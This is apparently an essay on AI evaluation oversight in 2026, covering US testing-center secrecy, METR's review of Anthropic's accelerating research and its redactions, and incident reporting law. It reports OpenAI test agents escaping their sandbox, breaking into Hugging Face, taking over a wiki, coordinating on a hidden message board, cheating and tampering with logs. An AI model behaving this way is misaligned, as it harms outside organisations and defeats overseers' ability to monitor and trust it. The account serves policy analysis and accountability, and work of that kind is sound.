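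Its second, simpler proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, after consulting the NSA and CISA. Early access to a model that finds security flaws is valuable, and a rural hospital that doesn't get access currently cannot tell whether it failed a test or was never considered. Published criteria would also make it harder to favour companies with political connections.

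### What the center stopped publishing

In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, the Associated Press wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI completed its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open model, on 8 July, and NIST (2026) released the results on 17 July. The center has since published an assessment of GLM-5.3 and, jointly with Britain's institute, one of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST's list in early December also included practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people perform a task. The draft is open for comment until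 22 February 2027.

But every model assessment in the list since June is of a Chinese model, with American models included for comparison. For example, the center found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Readers can therefore learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of the newest American ones. Even if every assessment is accurate, publishing only those of foreign competitors makes the center look like it is promoting American products.

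The reports on Chinese models may also have become less complete. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why the center no longer published findings on the models' propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026).

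The government has been slow to explain its new process. The voluntary framework for developers was due by 1 August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. The Federation of American Scientists could find no public definition of "covered frontier model" in October.

### The case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. A realistic cyber benchmark may contain working attacks, some on software the government uses. If the government reported what an unreleased model can do, criminals and foreign governments could also learn which model to steal before hospitals and banks have had time to fix their systems.

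Keeping the questions secret also keeps the test useful. If developers can see them, a model may learn the answers in training and score well without being any more capable. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, makes this point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale developed the benchmark, DualChem, with the center under a 2025 agreement. DualChem measures how much models help people with chemistry that could have harmful uses.

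DualChem also shows how much a tester can reveal without giving away the test. Scale keeps the 600 questions from developers, but it announced that about 30 frontier models were generally 50 percent accurate and that the best reached about 67 percent. More worryingly, it reported that models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use. These results wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, and developers can use them to see which behaviour to fix.

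The reports on Chinese models are harder to reconcile with a general need for secrecy. The NIST assessment of Kimi K3 might help an attacker choose a free hacking tool, since it states that the model outperforms GLM-5.2, previously the open model with the strongest cyber capabilities. The government evidently decided that the warning was worth the risk. The same reasoning should apply to many American models once they are on sale, but not to unreleased ones, whose developers also have trade secrets to protect.

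The Congressional Research Service notes that a collection of sensitive model details in federal systems could attract hackers. Classifying the details makes them harder to steal, but it also concentrates them in one place, which becomes an especially valuable target.

A sensible rule would let the agencies keep the test questions secret permanently and the results secret until the trusted partners have repaired their systems. An attacker would learn very little from the criteria for choosing partners, the number of models tested or the names of the models that had completed a test, so the agencies have much less reason to withhold them.

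### What outsiders can no longer check

The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention Congress or the public. Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings, but they cannot repeat the contents in a public hearing. In the letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) could quote from a US-British evaluation because the two institutes had published it.

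Researchers outside government cannot rerun the analysis behind a secret benchmark to find mistakes. In Allegheny County, one result about the child welfare tool reversed when researchers reran their analysis with corrected data. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let the center publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argues that open findings also benefit future researchers and the many private groups that test models.

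The public's main problem is that it cannot tell why the government has not commented on a released model. The model may have passed the test or been too weak to need one, the company may have declined to take part, or the NSA may have found a serious problem that the company did not fix. New Yorkers likewise cannot tell why an employer has published no hiring audit. By contrast, federal researchers publish their crash test data for cars, so a buyer can see how a particular vehicle performed.

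### Reporting to the White House

The center has never had much legal protection from the president, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. Lutnick could re-establish it, and the White House could remove its director within a week. The recent changes further reduce its already limited independence from the White House.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in about April 2026 Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the center. Cairncross's office later asked companies to withhold models from British testers. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.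 A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same arrangement or a wider version of it. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

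Critics told the Associated Press that the center might alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters of the move think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience supports this view, since officials there gained influence by working closely with the prime minister. But Britain's institute has continued to publish, including a report on its own mistakes, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if ministers start to interfere. When a body reports to politicians and its findings are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a change was made for technical or political reasons.

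An informal reporting arrangement makes congressional oversight even harder. If the center formally reports to the Commerce Secretary but its staff take instructions from the White House, a congressional committee may not know whom to question about a decision, and each office could refer the committee to the other.

### What Congress has proposed

On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

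Obernolte called $20 million insufficient for the center's responsibilities and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. Another withdrawn amendment would have removed a limit on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported more money but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill. OpenAI has also asked policymakers for more money and support for the center.

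Other proposals go further. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. A draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combines a permanent center with rules on frontier safety, but it would override many state AI laws. Losing those laws would be a poor exchange if the federal center remained small and its most important results stayed secret.

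The center's main problems in 2026 were the removal of a director, the pause in publication and unclear lines of authority. Congress could address these by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the center to publish unclassified summaries by a deadline and send the full results to named committees. The White House might still object to a particular summary, but it would have to tell Congress that it was withholding it. Putting the center into law would make it harder to abolish, and a larger budget would let it test more models, but neither would have prevented most of what happened in 2026.

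## METR's assessment of Anthropic

While the US testing center published little about American models, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, one of the companies that build them. METR is a third-party evaluator, an organization that assesses a developer's systems and is neither the developer nor the government. It had no legal right of access. Anthropic let it in voluntarily, could refuse individual requests, and could cut non-public information from the published report. In November 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also disclosed that Anthropic had cut most of the evidence METR found most informative.

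### METR's staff, money and rules

METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, as well as leadership and policy staff. The organization depends on donations, and its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income by helping the EU's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. On its *Updates* page, METR reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

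METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it accepts large numbers of free tokens (the small units of text that AI companies charge for processing), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic did not pay METR for this assessment but supplied tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

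Because of these rules, no developer can threaten to stop paying METR. A developer can still withhold tokens or access, and donors cannot replace the access. The rules also cannot remove every personal conflict of interest. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the person's work. Such conflicts will probably recur, because AI companies and evaluators want to hire many of the same people.

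### How METR measured the acceleration

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR asked whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster and how much of any increase was due to AI. If each model helps build the next, the acceleration could compound, leaving outsiders less and less time to test each model before its successor arrives.

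The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the data covered unreleased models and included the dates when most employees got access to each model. An outsider who tracks only product launches would miss a model that Anthropic used for its own research and never sold.

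The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = growth rate since October 2025 ÷ growth rate before October 2025

The result was 1.9. If the score had previously risen by 10 points a year, for example, it would now be rising by 19. But the answer depends heavily on how METR does the calculation:

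| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

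The confidence interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include or from assumptions such as how task difficulty varies. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does. Newer benchmarks might help show which is right, since Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on many existing ones.

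The benchmarks alone therefore provide moderate evidence for a doubling. The team's judgment also relied on other internal evidence, which the public largely cannot see. Even with that evidence, the team was not unanimous.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said the biggest of these was probably hiring.

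The interviews help explain how AI could speed up research. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but with AI they could try far more ideas. In informal emoji polls, employees also estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for the results, and all ten may fail.

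METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic, such as a shortage of data or computing power. It also found that AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw signs that it might soon. These findings concern tasks that a computer program or language model can grade. Progress could be slower on work that is harder to define, such as deciding which research question to pursue.

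### The August risk report and Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models. In the August 2026 report, it said that AI made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) explains that the baseline is how fast the research would go without AI.

METR's headline figure instead compares current progress with past progress. If progress doubled from one unit a year to two, and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the company would have made 1.2 units a year without the additional AI help. That help would therefore have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI's full effect would be larger, because AI was already helping before October 2025. The company's statement and METR's estimate can therefore both be roughly correct.

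METR based its objection on the private version of the risk report. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration there was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. A reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

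In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement matters because a company that sets its own threshold can delay the consequences of crossing it by reporting a figure just below it.

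METR (2026) had already objected in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. The report relied partly on a survey of how employees used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the survey's size and wording. METR also found that the report paid too little attention to the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

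On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies to acceleration the company either observes or expects. Anthropic said it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

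The timing is the only evidence that METR prompted the change. Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion from its own data, and it did not concede in its explanation that the August models had crossed the threshold. To show that METR made a difference, Anthropic would have to publish when it began to reconsider and which evidence persuaded it.

### What different levels of access can establish

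Many early evaluations gave outsiders only black-box access, meaning they could send a model questions and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that evaluators need more than this. Evaluators who can also examine and modify a model's internals can attack it more effectively and have a better chance of explaining its behaviour. Access to documents about training and deployment lets them look for problems in how the company built the model.

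Work since then has made the differences more concrete:

| What the evaluator can use | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from the public version | How the model behaves in the tests, with safeguards on | What it could do without safeguards; whether it held back |
| The model's written reasoning as well | Some cases of cheating or deliberate underperformance | Whether the model leaves important steps out of its reasoning |
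| Weights and other internals | Abilities that appear only after further training; some causes of behaviour | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Company records and interviews | How fast models improve; how employees use them | Whether the records are complete and accurate |
| The company's working systems | Whether internal monitoring catches a realistic attack | Weaknesses in the parts the evaluator did not test |

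METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 shows the value of seeing a model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of that reasoning detected many cases of cheating. An evaluator who saw only the final answers could have mistaken this cheating for skill. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

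This access required METR to work under a non-disclosure agreement and let OpenAI's lawyers review the report, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. METR acknowledged that this differed from its usual independent reporting.

In 2026 METR also tested companies' defences from the inside. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents within Anthropic and found several new weaknesses. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, also found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its working systems, but METR has not verified this and would need OpenAI to give it access again to do so.

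An evaluator can have a rare form of access without having the more common ones. For its November assessment, METR saw confidential records that few evaluators ever see, but it neither requested nor received the unreleased models. It could analyse Anthropic's benchmark scores in several ways, but it could not rerun the tests on those models, which an ordinary customer can do with a model on sale.

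Access to a company's records also reveals risks that pre-release testing would miss. In 2025 METR argued that models can be dangerous before their public release, since a company may use them internally for months. Even a perfect evaluation on launch day would reveal little about how much a model had already contributed to its successor.

### How unequal resources limit the questions

METR's $71 million in commitments is a lot for an evaluator, but Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public two weeks after METR's report, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). METR had less than 90 cents in commitments for every $1,000 Anthropic raised. Neither figure is an annual budget, and Anthropic must pay for far more than evaluation, but the comparison gives an idea of how much computing and staff each could buy.

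The labour for the November assessment was a small expense even for METR. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about six person-months, which would have cost about $130,000 at the $250,000 a year assumed earlier for the US center's technical staff. Six person-months is far less than the minimum of 40 that Stein and colleagues gave for one thorough evaluation, though METR was studying a company's rate of progress, not testing a model.

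The best way to measure AI's effect on research would be an experiment. Anthropic could randomly assign some teams to work without its newest models, then compare their results with those of other teams over several months. This would take time and computing power, and only Anthropic could order it. METR had to infer the effect from trends, interviews and existing records, so it could only guess at the 80 percent.

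A university could cheaply recalculate a published trend, but few institutions could afford to train a frontier model to check whether Anthropic's research methods save as much effort as its data suggest. Even METR relies partly on free tokens from AI companies to run its evaluations. An evaluator that depends on a developer in this way will find it easier to study questions that interest the developer, or at least do not inconvenience it.

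Still, a larger budget or more staff would not have solved every problem. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public therefore has no outside figure for the share of computing power that Anthropic devotes to safety.

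Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for external evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has supported giving them the same access as employees. This could make evaluators much better informed. But if a company can exclude them from meetings or databases, it still sets the terms of their work.

### Should Anthropic have redacted the evidence?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table describing what it could and could not discuss.

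Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because if the evidence showed which methods had produced the largest gains, rivals could copy them, and a report meant to warn people about rapid AI progress would accelerate it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

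Leaks are also a reasonable concern. METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026). These restrictions also limit how many METR staff can check a colleague's conclusions.

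Anthropic alone decided which information would help a rival. Evidence can be both useful to competitors and embarrassing to the company, and a reader who sees only the redaction cannot tell which consideration mattered more. The company was also about to sell shares. Signs of rapid progress might have attracted investors, but regulators might have worried if they saw signs that the company was losing control of that progress. These incentives are a good reason not to leave the decision to Anthropic, though they do not show that it redacted anything in bad faith.

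Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He observes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away. To test that extrapolation, readers need the kinds of evidence that Anthropic removed, such as the details of the bottlenecks.

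METR's right to describe the redactions is valuable because readers at least know that important evidence exists and roughly what it concerns. Readers also have some reason to trust METR, since it criticized Anthropic's August report and said that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. METR acknowledged that such criticism could affect its future access to companies.

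The redactions may also result from METR's unusually deep access. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A company may be willing to show an evaluator its most sensitive data only if it can keep the data out of the report. A strict rule against redaction could therefore give the public a report that is fully checkable but based on much less interesting evidence.

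Letting an outside party read the full Anthropic assessment would be better than publishing it. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR suggested in 2025 that companies could share sensitive information with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR also recognized a risk that disclosure rules would discourage companies from looking for problems. A government institute or another evaluator could read the assessment and report publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether each redaction was necessary. Rivals would learn almost nothing from this report, and Anthropic would give up only its sole control over redactions.

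### Illinois and the supply of auditors

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

An annual audit would also make it easier to compare years. METR could study Anthropic only when the company agreed, and nobody has published a comparable assessment of how fast each of its main rivals is accelerating. But a required audit would be much less useful if the auditor saw only policies and summaries. To repeat METR's work, an Illinois auditor would need benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of internal use and interviews with researchers. It would also need a way to report unreasonable redactions.

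Whether there are enough qualified auditors depends on how much each audit covers. Suppose the law covers six developers, and each annual audit examines ten subjects that each take six person-months, the time METR spent on acceleration. The audits would take 360 person-months a year, or 30 people working full-time. That is more than the 25 technical staff METR lists, all of whom have other work, but it is a small number for an industry that can raise $81 billion in one share sale. Audits that include thorough tests of every major model would need several times as many people.

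Accounting and security firms could probably supply people to check whether a developer follows its written procedures. Far fewer people could have noticed that "not yet by a factor of 2" was a misleading summary of Anthropic's private data, and many of them work for AI developers.

If developers pay for the audits, as companies usually do, METR could fill the gap only by dropping its rule against taking their money or by working for free. Illinois has about a year before the audits begin. It could use that time to find out how many firms can do them and to settle who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, and who decides on redactions.

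## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and incident reporting

Even the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could miss an incident that lasts a few days. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the attack but did not know whose agents were behind it. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own.

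### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws with some safeguards off. The agents being tested tried to cheat by looking for the answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

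| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI's responders to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, added protections and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
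| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring picked up the break-in | Hugging Face contained the attack and told law enforcement |
| 16 July | Hugging Face still did not know which model was responsible | Told the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's announcement | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI received an alert about activity inside its own systems | Investigated, seeing no link to Hugging Face |
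| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored | Told Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI's tools worked fairly well, raising two alerts before the attack on Hugging Face began, but people handled the alerts poorly. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders came across it again on 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not recognize its significance. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

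The discovery on 20 July was also partly luck. The alert that led to it concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without those attacks, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out. Hugging Face might then have traced the agents itself, because its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. The safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model, on its own computers. A government office that investigates incidents would need a similar model ready in advance.

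### What outsiders could check

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July. Those warnings became public five weeks later, in the technical report of 26 August.

The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for what its staff knew before the breach. Hugging Face had published its own account before OpenAI knew it was involved, but Hugging Face could describe only the attack on its own systems. The DIGITAL SME Alliance slightly overstated the problem when it complained that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible.

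OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, which checked OpenAI's key findings. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI redacted nothing important to the three investigators' conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, and that some had tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating look legitimate.

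OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives these as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's publication of the same title (2026) gives 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, when OpenAI staff first saw the problem. The investigation also focused on how the agents behaved, not on why employees let the work continue.

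METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to search training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, repeat some of the training with parts of the data removed. Only the developer can provide that access, and it can currently refuse to do so.

### Does the AI Act cover a test?

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, explains that Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The duty to report serious incidents applies to providers whose models are already on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) ("EU sends first information requests on general-purpose AI models, focusing on systemic risk")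 adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release. OpenAI's research model would therefore be exempt on both grounds.

The exemption lets researchers experiment without meeting rules written for products. It makes sense as long as a model under test can affect only the laboratory, which was no longer true in July.

The best argument for applying the EU AI Act is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties as its provider. OpenAI could reply that it was testing Sol internally, without the safeguards customers get. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the research model had carried out the same attack alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

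The Act's exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The agents' escape fits that definition poorly, even though they attacked a real company.

### The Commission's inquiries

Anthropic faces the same legal question, because its models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies. According to Constantin, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked leading developers, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

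On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

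People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly, even though they happened during internal research. The Commission could then argue that a company selling advanced models in Europe has to consider what its tests might do to other people, without having to argue that every test is subject to the Act. If the courts rejected that argument, legislators would have to narrow the exemption to bring internal tests under the Act.

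The dates create another difficulty, because the Office gained its enforcement powers only three weeks after the breach.

### Three reporting duties

California and New York have passed laws on incident reporting. The EU's AI Act also requires it, and a voluntary code of practice sets out the details.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement of the Act from August 2026 |
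| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Fines under the AI Act |

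SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, steals them or alters them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

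New York's definition follows California's closely. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days.

The Hugging Face breach fits the code's cybersecurity category far better than it fits anything in SB 53. Nobody was hurt, so only SB 53's clause on deception could apply. The attempted log tampering might qualify, but the clause excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception, so it is arguable whether the exclusion applies. It would be odd if California's main law on dangerous AI did not require a report of such an attack.

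The offices that receive the reports also differ in what they can do with them. California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 requires it to review developers' reports and, from 2027, to publish an anonymized annual summary. The law gives the office no new power to inspect a developer's systems and does not require it to hire AI specialists. The attorney general, not the office, can sue a large developer that fails to report.

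New York's office will be able to make rules, and it sits in a department that already examines banks and insurers. The department's examiners therefore know how to question reluctant companies, though probably few of them have investigated an AI agent. In New York, too, the attorney general will bring the court cases. Neither state's law specifies how many investigators its office must have.

The AI Office is the best equipped of the three, with about 40 people in its safety unit and the power to demand documents and access to models. It also faces the clearest doubts about whether the law lets it investigate a test.

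### A developer reports only what it notices

None of these rules would have prevented the breach. OpenAI realized what had happened on 20 July. Counting from then, it would have had until 23 July to report under New York's 72-hour limit, until 25 July under the code's five-day limit, and until 4 August under California's 15-day limit. OpenAI went public on 21 July, before all three deadlines.

A warning would have been much more useful around 26 May, when staff first saw agents reaching the internet. If the duty to report had started then, even California's deadline would have fallen on 10 June, a month before the attack. But no rule clearly required a report at that point, because nobody had been harmed yet, and shorter deadlines would not change that.

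A reporting duty depends on the developer at three points:

share of incidents a regulator learns about = share detected × share recognized as reportable × share reported

If a developer detects 60 percent of incidents, recognizes half of those as reportable and honestly reports every one, the regulator learns of 30 percent. Fines for failing to report mainly affect the last of these rates, which is already 100 percent in this example.

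Two other cases show how detection and recognition can fail. In September outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident"), the AI Office had received no formal report about it. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI was right, there may have been nothing to report, but the Office could not consider the question until someone outside the company raised it.

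In the other case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. The two accounts may differ over what counts as a formal report. Either way, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the requirement to report "without undue delay".

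In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the wiki incident was serious enough to require a report. Companies have commercial reasons to interpret the reporting threshold narrowly. To counter this, the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis also notes that, under the code, signatories are to consider near misses when they identify risks and update their safety plans, but do not have to report them individually.

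A modest extension would require developers to keep a log of near misses and show it to regulators on request. There is a good precedent in aviation, where NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. The events of late May would belong in such a log. Regulators would still need enough staff to notice which entries mattered, something OpenAI's own responders failed to do.

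Reporting rules can also discourage detection, because a developer that installs better monitoring finds more incidents to report and looks worse than a rival that doesn't monitor. OpenAI has a system that reviews agents' actions in its products, but had not been using it on the tests. When the company later ran it on some records of the attack, it found that the system would have flagged many dangerous actions. A duty to monitor internal tests would therefore probably have helped more than any reporting deadline.

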